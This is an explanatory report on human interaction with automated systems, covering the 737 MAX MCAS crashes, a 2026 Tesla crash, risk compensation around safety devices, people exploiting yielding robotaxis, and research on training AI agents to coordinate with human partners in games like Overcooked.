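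On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The same kind of failure occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them, but the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim commands, which suggests that the switches were on again. Five seconds later, the stabiliser moved nose-down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

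This crew seems to have identified the problem and chosen the right procedure, but never got the aircraft back to a steady state. That reading is tentative, because the NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports. The NTSB (2019) also said it had not analysed the pilots' actions, which it left to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. It did find that the crews responded differently on all three flights and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

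The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and the makers of all other large passenger aircraft certified in the United States to reconsider any assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to account for every alert that might accompany a failure. It also asked for proven methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action. As early as 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had found no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

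By the time of the report, Boeing had developed new MCAS software. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, with software that compares the two sensors. The comparison makes a false activation less likely, so it helps even if pilots respond no better than before. It does not solve the problem for other aircraft whose makers relied on similar assumptions.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

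The pilots of the 737 MAX were trying to take control from a machine that had gone wrong. Investigators of a 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, have not said that the machine failed, and it is unclear whether the driver meant to take control.

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gives the preliminary facts of a crash on the evening of 19 June. A Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with a 30-mile-an-hour limit, and the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's partial automation. Data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. At the end of the street, where traffic has to turn right, the car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 miles an hour, killing a woman inside.

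The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) contrasts this with the finding that he had overridden it, but both can be true, because he could have switched the software on, as the NTSB says he did, and later overridden it without realizing.

Court documents give more detail, but these are allegations, and the driver faces a manslaughter charge. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), he told investigators that he had "passed out" and last remembered driving on a highway with the software on. Tests for a seizure, stroke or heart attack were negative, and doctors found no alcohol or street drugs. The documents allege that the car accelerated for six seconds, that he never touched the brake, and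 that he had searched online for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid".

None of this establishes why he pressed the pedal. He may have fainted with his foot on it, since a faint may leave no trace in those tests. He may have mistaken it for the brake, which would also explain why he never pressed the brake. Or he may have accelerated on purpose. The searches suggest that he found the software too cautious, but many drivers could feel that way without wanting to drive at 70 on a residential street. The pedal data would look much the same in all three cases.

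It is also unclear what the software was doing in the last few seconds. The NTSB wrote that the driver "manually overrode" it, which leaves open whether it was still sending steering commands. Covering Katy's *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash* notes that the report does not determine the cause. The final report may take until mid-2028, since Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* put it 12 to 24 months away when the investigation began. Until then, the crash is good evidence that a driver's input can override automation with fatal results, but we can infer little from it about what the driver was thinking.

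Designers face a difficulty because a pedal press normally counts as a decision. Drivers need to be able to override automation that is wrong, and a car that ignored the accelerator could leave someone stranded in front of a lorry. But a car could treat six seconds of full acceleration towards the end of a residential street as a probable error, whichever explanation was true.

### Earlier warnings and safe stops

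In the lognormal example, warning drivers 8 seconds ahead instead of 4 cuts late responses from 32 per cent to 5 per cent. The real benefit would be smaller if people used the extra time to finish what they were doing. The car would also have to recognise the problem about 244 metres away, and some failures are failures to recognise it. According to the Associated Press, NHTSA began an investigation, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million Teslas, after crashes in which the self-driving feature failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility.

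If the car does recognise the problem, it can also start slowing down without waiting for the driver. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour stops in 156 metres. It would travel 244 metres before a driver who took 8 seconds to respond touched the brake. So a machine that can give a long enough warning can often stop by itself, and very slow human responses then cause fewer crashes.

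Stopping can also be dangerous. Other vehicles can hit a car that halts in a fast lane, as two Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars in 2024. The car should preferably stop on the hard shoulder, but it needs working steering and sensors to get there. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so the nearest equivalent for MCAS is to do nothing when its two sensors disagree.

### Shared and traded control

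Warnings and automatic stops don't help when the machine doesn't detect its own failure. One way to prepare for such silent failures is to keep the driver steering all the time. In shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel, and each can sense the other's corrections. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a driving simulator with 24 people. The car drove at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour along a country road, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles approached. The participants could steer but had no pedals. Once in every automated trial, the automation steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and the car would hit it unless the driver intervened.

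Under traded control, the automation gave up the steering as soon as the driver turned the wheel with more than a small force, and began to take it back once she had applied less than that force for a second. This could easily confuse a driver who had just swerved around the motorcycle and relaxed her grip. The researchers deliberately used simple versions of both methods, and left out the warnings and takeover requests that a better traded system would have.

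Drivers reacted faster with shared control than with traded control, kept a larger time margin from the motorcycle, and needed less force at the wheel. The difference in reaction time is hard to interpret because George and colleagues measured it differently in the two conditions. With traded control, a reaction began when the driver took over the steering. With shared control, it began when the driver's force opposed the automation's, and a driver already holding the wheel might produce such a force before noticing anything. The time margin is better evidence for shared control because the researchers calculated it the same way in both conditions, but that difference was much smaller.

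The experiment also tested human attention under favourable conditions. The researchers told participants that the automation might cause collisions, and it then failed in every trial. Each trial lasted less than two minutes. A driver whose car has steered well for a year would probably be slower under either method. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary because the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and were all students or researchers at one university.

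The driver and the automation opposed each other about as forcefully under shared control as in the other condition, and the stronger this conflict, the less people felt that the car understood them. Some participants complained that the automation resisted their steering. A shared system would have to be weak enough for the driver to overpower easily when it is wrong with high confidence, but a weaker system also helps less when the driver makes a mistake.

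### Practice

Practice should help most when people already know that something is wrong but rarely get to carry out the response. Pilots can rehearse emergencies in a simulator, but most drivers never practise taking over from a failing machine.

The 737 MAX accidents are a reason to choose carefully what people practise. A pilot who rehearses a runaway stabiliser with no other alarms learns the procedure but does not practise recognising when to use it. A better exercise would start with the faulty sensor and include the stick shaker, the conflicting instruments and the repeated movements of the stabiliser. It would continue until the aircraft was in trim again, and pilots would not be told in advance which failure was coming. Even then, they would know they were in a simulator and that something was about to fail.

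## How people change their behaviour around safer machines

Behavioural adaptation is a change in how people act because of a new machine or safety device. In exploitation, people take advantage of a machine they know will give way. In risk compensation, they take more risk because a device protects them, as when a driver follows the car ahead more closely because he knows his brakes are good. Practice and earlier warnings do little about such a driver, though they help people who want to prevent an accident but can't act in time.

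People can take more risks around a safer machine without overrelying on it. A driver who reads messages because he thinks his car will stop for a parked truck may be wrong about the car, but one who cuts in front of a robotaxi because he expects it to brake is usually right. The second driver is responding to incentives, as an idealised rational agent would, so removing his biases would not stop him. His behaviour can still make the engineers' design estimate wrong if they assumed that people would go on behaving as before.

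### Safer cars and riskier driving

The first US car safety regulations, in 1966, required seat belts and other devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without them. In a 1975 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman reported that the death statistics showed almost none of this benefit. He told Chicago Booth Review (2016) he had concluded that the regulations provoked more reckless driving and caused more accidents. By his account, they saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians were killed.

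Suppose a device removes a share $e$ of the risk when behaviour stays the same, and people then behave in a way that is riskier by a share $b$. The remaining risk, as a fraction of the original, is

$$(1 - e)(1 + b).$$

If a device halves the risk and behaviour becomes 40 per cent riskier, the remaining risk is $0.5 \times 1.4 = 0.7$ of the original, which is still a 30 per cent cut. The gain vanishes only if behaviour doubles the risk. In general, a device that removes a fraction $e$ of the risk has no net benefit if behaviour becomes riskier by a fraction $b = e/(1-e)$, so people can cancel the benefit of a weak device much more easily than that of a strong one. For a device that removes 10 per cent of the risk, behaviour that is 11 per cent riskier is enough. Peltzman's result required driving to become only about 20 per cent deadlier.

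A safety device may protect its users but put other people at greater risk. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people killed on the roads are in cars and 20 are on foot. A new device halves a car occupant's chance of dying in a crash, but drivers respond by taking more risks, so crashes of every kind rise by 40 per cent. Deaths in cars fall from 80 to 56, but pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 28.

Later researchers found much less offsetting than Peltzman had. A reanalysis that distinguished cars from motorcycles and dropped some of his indirect measures found that regulation had reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving in US data over time, but the safety devices' direct effect was far larger. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre, reviewed the literature and concluded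 that behavioural adaptation sometimes offsets the intended effect of a safety measure.

Partial offsetting is also what one would expect of a rational driver. Say he chooses the speed $v$ that minimises the cost of his travel time plus the expected cost of a crash,

$$\frac{T}{v} + L k v^2,$$

where $T$ sets the value of his time, $L$ is the cost of a crash, and $k$ is how dangerous the car is at a given speed. The best speed satisfies $v^3 = T/(2Lk)$, so his crash risk, $kv^2$, is proportional to $k^{1/3}$. If better brakes halve $k$, he drives 26 per cent faster and his risk falls by 21 per cent instead of 50. He has misjudged nothing, and he also gets home sooner. The formula is only an illustration, and a driver stuck in traffic, who can't speed up, would get nearly the full 50 per cent.

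### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis holds that people have a level of risk they are willing to accept, and that they adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it, much as a thermostat restores the temperature of a room. In *Target Risk 2*, Wilde argues that airbags, seat-belt laws and speed rules fail to reduce casualties as intended because they do not change the level of risk people are willing to accept.

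Wilde therefore prefers to reward people for avoiding accidents. He describes a German scheme that paid professional drivers 350 marks for each half-year without an accident that was their fault. Direct accident costs fell to less than a third of their previous level in the first year and stayed there for over three decades. In a California experiment, drivers earned a free one-year extension of their licence for each accident-free year, and the accident rate fell by 22 per cent in the first year. These results are good evidence that incentives work, but they don't show that people have a target level of risk. The driver in the formula above would also slow down if a crash cost him a bonus, because the lost bonus adds to $L$.

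People will take enough extra risk to fully offset a safety device's benefit only if they notice the device, judge its effect correctly, and care about little besides injury. An airbag makes a crash less likely to kill a driver, but he still has to pay for a wrecked car, so he has reason not to drive so much less carefully that his risk of death returns to its earlier level.

### What happened with anti-lock brakes

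Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without them, recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983, and later studied how the drivers drove. The brakes had done well in tests, but the cabs with them were in about as many accidents as the others. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. Random assignment makes this better evidence than Peltzman's statistics, since careful drivers could not have chosen the safer cabs.

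A later comparison, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, found that drivers of taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely. It found no difference in speed, possibly because the traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own speed.

Ordinary crash records fit the taxi results, but they have other explanations. NHTSA summarised studies in which extra single-vehicle crashes almost cancelled the advantage of anti-lock brakes. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and among women who drove cars with the brakes, even when they knew about the system. TRL suggested that younger men might be better able to press the pedal hard enough, which would be a design fault rather than a change in how much risk people take. In data from five US states, the brakes cut the risk of running into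 the car ahead on wet roads by about 32 per cent but raised the risk of being hit from behind by about 30 per cent. This suggests a further cause, because a car that stops in a shorter distance gives the driver behind less room, however carefully its own driver behaves.

Racing may be where drivers' behaviour comes closest to fully offsetting safety improvements. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers know their cars unusually well and earn their living by going faster, so they have far more reason than commuters to respond to safety improvements by speeding up.

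### The crosswalk game

A pedestrian at a crossing without a signal can wait or step out, and an approaching driver can stop or keep going. This is a game of chicken, in which each player does best by going first while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the game to automated cars. Pedestrians often wait for a human driver because the driver may be distracted or refuse to stop. If they know that an automated car will always stop, they no longer have that reason to wait.

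Liability gives carmakers a strong motive to build cars that avoid any contact with pedestrians. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, an article in Maclean's, noted that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles.

Millard-Ball mainly predicted a change in traffic rather than accidents. According to UC Santa Cruz, his university, he thinks automated cars may help make neighbourhoods better for walking, but that people may be slower to adopt cars that keep giving way to pedestrians and get held up in cities.

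A safer machine can lead to more accidents even when people respond to it rationally. In an invented example, a pedestrian considers being hit 10,000 times as bad as waiting, so it is rational for her to step out only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 10,000. If human drivers fail to stop once in 100 times, she waits. If automated cars fail to stop once in 100,000 times, she steps out. The automated car is 1,000 times as reliable, yet collisions rise from none to 10 in every million encounters. An engineer who tested the car only with pedestrians used to human drivers would not have predicted those collisions, because those pedestrians would have waited.

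### Experiments on exploiting machines

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested whether people treat a cooperative machine worse than a cooperative person. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk to play games for small sums. Each participant played once and knew whether the partner was a human or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as human players had.

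In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then share, which gives them 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, both players choose at the same time, and each gains by defecting if the other cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate earns most by cooperating too.

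| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People cooperated significantly less with the AI than with a human only where they could gain by exploiting it. Distrust does not explain the difference, because they expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human. A wish to beat machines can't be the main reason either, because the difference was not significant in the Stag Hunt, where defecting would have beaten the machine but cost the player money. In another game, where the partner had taken a risk purely to be kind, 43 per cent of people returned the kindness to a human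 and 22 per cent to an AI. People who exploited the AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a human.

The result was less stable in Chicken, the game that most resembles a crossing. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust and Chicken games with different descriptions of the AI, people still exploited it in the Trust game, but more people cooperated in Chicken than before. The researchers attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. Players could gain at most 60 cents by exploiting a cooperative partner, and nobody could get hurt. A robotaxi may also have passengers, and people may be less willing to delay or endanger them than to take points from a program.

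The effect differs between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the earlier American players in the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. As second players in the Trust game, 56 per cent of the Japanese participants cooperated with an AI and 66 per cent with a human, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two rates were almost equal. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

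A sample of this size could still miss a real gap of 10 percentage points. De Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, had found that participants from both countries cooperated less with machines, although giving the machine a face of a suitable ethnicity weakened the effect. Karpus is therefore guessing, as he makes clear, when he suggests in LMU's *Philosophy* that driverless taxis might catch on in Tokyo well before Berlin or New York.

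Repeated meetings may matter more than a single one. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) used an artificial player that acted on behalf of a human. People cooperated with it as much as with other humans in single games, but less in repeated ones. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) found high cooperation with a chatbot that could talk to its partner, at first comparable to the level between humans. Most road users meet a particular robotaxi only once, but may meet the same software every day.

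All of these experiments are games, so they can show that people are willing to exploit machines but not how often they do so in traffic. Some drivers are considerate towards automated cars. The driver in the Las Vegas crash, for example, had stopped to let the robotaxi pass.

### When constant yielding raises risk

*Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2023) connects exploitation with accidents by modelling a population of drivers who repeatedly meet automated cars. Each side can yield or push ahead. Drivers gradually shift towards whatever has brought them the larger reward, and they ignore the small risk of a crash. If the cars always yield, as a worst-case design would require, the drivers eventually always push ahead.

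Zhang and colleagues took the rewards and risks from a simulated narrow road, adjusted to represent four kinds of encounter. The table gives the risk of a harmful event per 100,000 encounters.

| Kind of encounter | Both yield | Car yields, driver pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Junction with stop signs | 78 | 109 |
| Narrow road with falling rocks | 147 | 134 |
| Changing lanes | 58 | 73 |
| Changing lanes at high speed | 57 | 44 |

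At the junction, exploitation makes the risk 40 per cent higher than if both yielded. But it lowers the risk on the hazardous road and in the high-speed lane change, because one vehicle going first means less time in danger or less sudden slowing. So designers can't assume that exploitation always raises the risk.

The model has no human participants. Under its assumptions, pushing ahead always gives a driver a better outcome against a car that yields, so drivers come to push ahead. Different assumptions can lead to the opposite conclusion. In another model, Moreno López, Reddel and colleagues found in *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* that unconditionally helpful AI agents can lead human-like agents to cooperate more than selectively helpful ones do.

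### Remedies and the risks they add

A car could discourage drivers from pushing ahead by yielding less predictably. With Zhang and colleagues' figures for the junction, a driver gains nothing on average by pushing ahead if the car yields only 74 per cent of the time. If the car yields slightly less often than that, the driver does better to yield. Once all drivers yield, the risk falls to about 86 per 100,000, compared with 109 for a car that always yields. But the car must then push ahead in about a quarter of encounters. Until drivers have learned this, some will push ahead at the same time, and the risk in those encounters is 147 per 100,000. Pedestrians don't have a car's body to protect them, and a child or a visitor may never have learned that the car sometimes pushes ahead. A company would probably struggle to defend a car that sometimes did not stop for someone in order to teach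 others to wait.

Mild self-interest may be enough for machines to gain people's cooperation. In games with 1,152 people, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, found that fair but slightly self-interested agents could win as much cooperation as humans did. A self-driving car might similarly take its turn at a junction instead of letting every other driver go first, but still brake whenever a collision is likely. Drivers could still exploit the braking, but they would gain less from the car giving way when there is no danger.

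Hiding the automation removes the cue that people exploit. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that the crosswalk game only works if pedestrians can recognise an automated car. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports experiments in which people behaved normally when they were unsure whether an AI was making the decisions. However, Karpus and colleagues warn that this uncertainty could also lead people to treat other humans as badly as they treat machines.

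Hiding which cars are automated would be dangerous in the crosswalk example. If all cars look alike, our pedestrian should not step out in front of one until about 99.1 per cent of them are automated, so hiding works for a long time. Past that point, she steps out in front of every car, including the few with human drivers, who fail to stop once in 100 times. This causes about 100 collisions per million encounters, ten times as many as if she could tell the cars apart and stepped out only for the automated ones.

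Fines reduce the incentive to step or cut in front of a robotaxi without making the car less safe. If cutting in saves a driver time worth 50 cents, a 200-dollar fine outweighs the gain once the chance of getting caught exceeds 1 in 400. The car's own cameras could supply the evidence, but they would also record everyone else on the street. Fines are less useful at a marked crossing, where the pedestrian may have the right of way and be breaking no law. Carmakers might also be tempted to rely on fines to keep people out of the road and let the car drive faster or leave smaller margins, which would put anyone who still steps out in more danger than before.

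## Coordinating with a partner who does not play optimally

People who cut in front of a robotaxi get ahead by holding it up. But a person and a machine can also collide when they have the same goal, as in Las Vegas, where the driver had stopped to let the Zoox robotaxi pass. Each has to predict what the other will do, and there is often more than one good way to share the task.

Suppose a person and a delivery robot reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. Only one can pass at a time, and it doesn't matter who goes first. The table gives the value of each outcome, which is the same for the person and the robot.

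| | Robot goes | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| Person goes | −10 | 1 |
| Person waits | 1 | 0 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In one equilibrium here, the person goes while the robot waits, and in another, the robot goes while the person waits. Both are worth 1, so even perfectly rational players have no basis for picking one over the other. If the two follow the same rule and choose at random, they do best if each goes one time in 12. They then collide in one meeting in 144 and both stand still in 84 per cent of meetings.

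People usually solve such problems with a convention, which *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. It is an equilibrium convention if neither player can expect a higher score by departing from it alone. Either "whoever is leaving the room goes first" or "whoever is carrying something goes first" would work at the doorway. But if the person follows the first rule and leaves empty-handed, while the robot follows the second and arrives with a parcel, both will go.

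Pairs who meet repeatedly can work out a convention as they go, but strangers at a doorway or a junction get only one attempt. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people playing the cooking game Overcooked started without a shared strategy, and their scores rose from one episode to the next.

### Guessing what the other will guess

Without a convention, a person may reason about what their partner will do. Economists describe this with level-k models, where k is the number of steps of reasoning about the other player. A level-0 player ignores the other player. A level-1 player assumes the other is at level 0 and makes the best response, a level-2 player assumes the other is at level 1, and so on. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to allow for level-0 players who do not choose their moves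 optimally.

At the doorway, a level-0 person keeps walking. A level-1 person expects the robot to keep moving, so she waits. A level-2 person expects the robot to wait for her, so she goes. The pattern continues, so people at even levels go and people at odd levels wait. A robot designed for level-1 people will go, and it will collide with anyone at level 0 or level 2. More steps of reasoning don't make the robot safer, because a level-2 robot does the same thing as a level-0 robot.

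### Merging in front of another car

A machine can instead estimate how often people yield, but the estimate may have to be very accurate. Suppose an automated car gains 1 by merging ahead of another car if the other driver yields, and loses 50 if he does not. The 50 is an average over everything that might follow, from hard braking to a crash. Waiting is worth 0. If $q$ is the probability that the driver yields, then

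$$EU(\text{go}) = q \times 1 + (1-q) \times (-50) = 51q - 50,$$

so going pays only if $q$ is above $50/51$, or about 98 per cent.

If the car's model gives a 99.5 per cent probability that the other driver will yield, going has an expected gain of 0.745, so the car goes. But if only 90 per cent of drivers yield in that situation, going has an expected loss of 4.1. The model's estimate is off by 9.5 percentage points, but drivers fail to yield 20 times as often as it predicted.

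A fairly ordinary error in the rationality coefficient, β, is enough to cause this. If yielding is better for the other driver by 10 units of value, the noisily rational model predicts a 99.5 per cent chance of yielding when β is 0.53, and 90 per cent when β is 0.22. Software that estimated β from unhurried drivers could well be wrong by this much about hurried ones.

A short run of successful merges may not reveal the problem, just as the factory worker did not learn about the worse lock from 2,000 clean checks. The car could avoid the loss by always waiting, though other drivers may learn to exploit that. It could also leave itself room to drop back when the prediction fails, which would reduce the loss to less than 50.

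### Training a machine with copies of itself

In self-play, a program plays against or alongside copies of itself, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. Self-play helped produce programs that beat human experts at Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that self-play works so well in games like Go because they are competitive. A program that prepares for a perfect opponent benefits when a human opponent makes a mistake. In their example, the program chooses a move that should earn it 3 points and gets 7 because the human errs.

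When both players share the score, a mistake by either one lowers the score for both. In the cooperative version of the example, the program chooses the move that earns 8 points if its human partner also plays perfectly. The human makes a mistake, and the pair gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

Self-play also settles on conventions that other partners may not share. When two copies of the doorway robot train together, the copy entering the room may by chance go first slightly more often. The copy leaving then scores higher by waiting, which makes going first more rewarding for the copy entering, until both follow this rule every time. Let $J(\pi, h)$ be the average score of the robot's policy $\pi$ with a partner who follows policy $h$. Self-play has raised $J(\pi, \pi)$ to 1, the maximum. With a person who lets whoever is leaving go first, the score is −10 when the robot is entering,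 because both go, and 0 when it is leaving, because both wait.

So self-play assumes that the partner is rational and has also settled on the same solution. The program has no experience of what to do when a partner departs from that solution. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of a cooking program whose partner always brought onions from the right, and which may not react sensibly to a person who brings them from the left. Carroll and colleagues recount that programs playing the card game Hanabi learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner could play the newest card, which no human would guess.

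### The 2019 Overcooked study

Carroll and colleagues tested their argument in a simplified version of Overcooked, which Laidlaw and Dragan later used. Each soup takes three onions and earns the team 20 points on delivery. They recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens, and trained a neural network to imitate the players' moves. They then trained an agent to score well with this network as its partner. A second network, trained on different games, replaced the human in simulated tests.

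The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the simulated human. The agent trained with a human model did much better. But a planning program that treated the first imitation of a human as an exact description of its partner got stuck in loops when paired with the second, and often earned little or nothing.

Next, 60 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk played in all five kitchens. Each person was paired with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model outscored the self-play methods in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, though smaller than in the simulations.

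The researchers excluded 41 games before this analysis. In some, the recording was incomplete or the player did nothing. In many others, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see when it would fail. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over simple self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Excluding such games is reasonable in a study of cooperation, but accident prevention also has to account for people who test a machine's limits.

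Carroll and colleagues suspect that the effect was weaker with people because people adapt. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually kept going round in one direction and collided with their human partners until the humans gave way. Once a player has learned which way such an agent goes, the team can do quite well. Learning this takes a few seconds in a game, but a driver may be seriously hurt in the first collision.

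The study did not establish why the human model helped. The imitation partner behaved less predictably than a self-play partner, so it may have helped only by exposing the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training with a small population of other agents had not solved the problem. They acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. Later researchers pursued this by creating more varied partners without human data.

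### Partners with biases, weaknesses and different kitchens

A set of simulated partners can look varied and still leave out some of the ways people play, because every partner is trained to maximise the game's score. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, showed this in a kitchen game where players could make onion or tomato soup, but the tomatoes were far away. All the simulated partners learned to make onion soup. The agent trained with them then added onions to a human partner's tomato soup, which made the soup worthless.

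To fix this, the researchers gave some partners hidden goals by rewarding them for events such as picking up a tomato, with the size of each reward chosen at random. They trained the final agent for the real score with 36 partners, half of which had hidden goals. When paired with a script that only put tomatoes in pots, this agent scored 278 points, while agents trained by earlier methods scored between 16 and 23.

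The difference was much smaller with people. Sixty volunteers, split among five kitchens, first played freely and then tried for a high score. In a kitchen with many kinds of order, teams with the new agent averaged 382.5 points, while teams with the other agents averaged 317 to 324. In the two simplest kitchens, all the agents did about equally well. During free play, people clearly preferred the new agent. The training biases were mostly preferences for certain ingredients or tasks, which differ from misjudging a risk or failing to look up.

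Choosing biases at random can waste training on partners the agent already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, used a second program, the adversary, to search for partners the agent played badly with. The danger is that the adversary will find partners who ruin the game on purpose. Sarkar and colleagues describe a version of this problem in earlier attempts. One player would put a plate in a strange place as a secret signal, then sabotage the game if its partner did not respond as a copy of itself would.

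Chaudhary and colleagues guarded against sabotage by letting the adversary choose only among partners produced by a model of cooperative play, which it could not alter. They also rewarded it for regret, defined as

$$\text{regret} = J(h, h) - J(\pi, h),$$

where $h$ is the partner and $\pi$ the agent in training. Suppose one partner scores 200 with a copy of itself but 80 with the agent. The regret is 120, so there is something for the agent to learn. A partner who stands in a corner might score 0 with a copy of itself and 0 with the agent, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. When the researchers rewarded the adversary just for low team scores, it did pick partners who stood in a corner.

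Forty people then played six rounds each, with a different agent every time. In the harder of two kitchens, teams with the new agent scored 38 per cent more than teams with the previous best method. In the other kitchen, the new agent was not significantly better than its two strongest rivals, possibly because all three were close to the maximum score. The size of the gain is more informative than the significance tests, because one comparison has a p-value of about $10^{-180}$, which 40 people could hardly produce if the test counted each of them once.

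These agents had all practised in the kitchens where people later tested them. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained six partners in computer-generated kitchens and saved a copy of each at early, middle and late stages of training to provide a range of skill. The final agent also had to predict what would happen next in the game, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner's moves.

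Zhang and colleagues had 73 people each play with six agents in one of two kitchens. The new agent had the best average score, although it had never trained in either kitchen and most of its rivals had. People rated it the most adaptive and the least likely to get in their way. It also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, with a well-trained simulated partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to finish filling it. With a poorly trained partner, it usually finished filling another pot itself so at least one soup would cook.

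These results support the idea that much of the benefit Carroll and colleagues credited to human data comes from variety in training. In Chaudhary and colleagues' study, an agent trained with an imitation of human players did significantly worse than the new agent in both kitchens. But the varied partners were all simulated, and an agent can only prepare for the kinds of mistakes its training partners make.

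### What people think the machine is doing

People watch a machine, guess its goal and act on the guess, but an agent trained with a fixed human model treats them as though they never respond to what it does. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot that must each fetch a different tool to put out a fire. The person is nearer the hydrant, so a robot that assumes she will take the nearest tool makes a long trip to the extinguisher. If the robot heads for the hydrant instead, she can see this and fetch the extinguisher herself, which is quicker.

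Their model of the person is a level-1 player who assumes that the machine moves as people do and updates her beliefs after every step. If $\lambda(g)$ is her initial probability that the machine is heading for goal $g$, then after $t$ moves

$$B(g) \propto \lambda(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g),$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$ is how likely she thinks move $a_i$ would be in situation $s_i$ if $g$ were the goal. Suppose there are two goals, a star and a triangle, and she considers them equally likely. She thinks a player heading for the star would move up 70 per cent of the time, and one heading for the triangle 40 per cent. Each upward move then multiplies the odds of the star by 1.75, and after three of them she is 84 per cent sure of it.

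Real people are much worse at this than the example suggests. Yu and colleagues showed 300 people four to eight moves by software players on a grid and asked which of two goals each player was heading for. When the software had not been trained to make its goal clear, people were right only 55 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did significantly better when it had been trained to choose moves that were easy to interpret under the researchers' belief model. So a direct route can be hard to read, and a robot may have to take a less efficient path to show where it is going.

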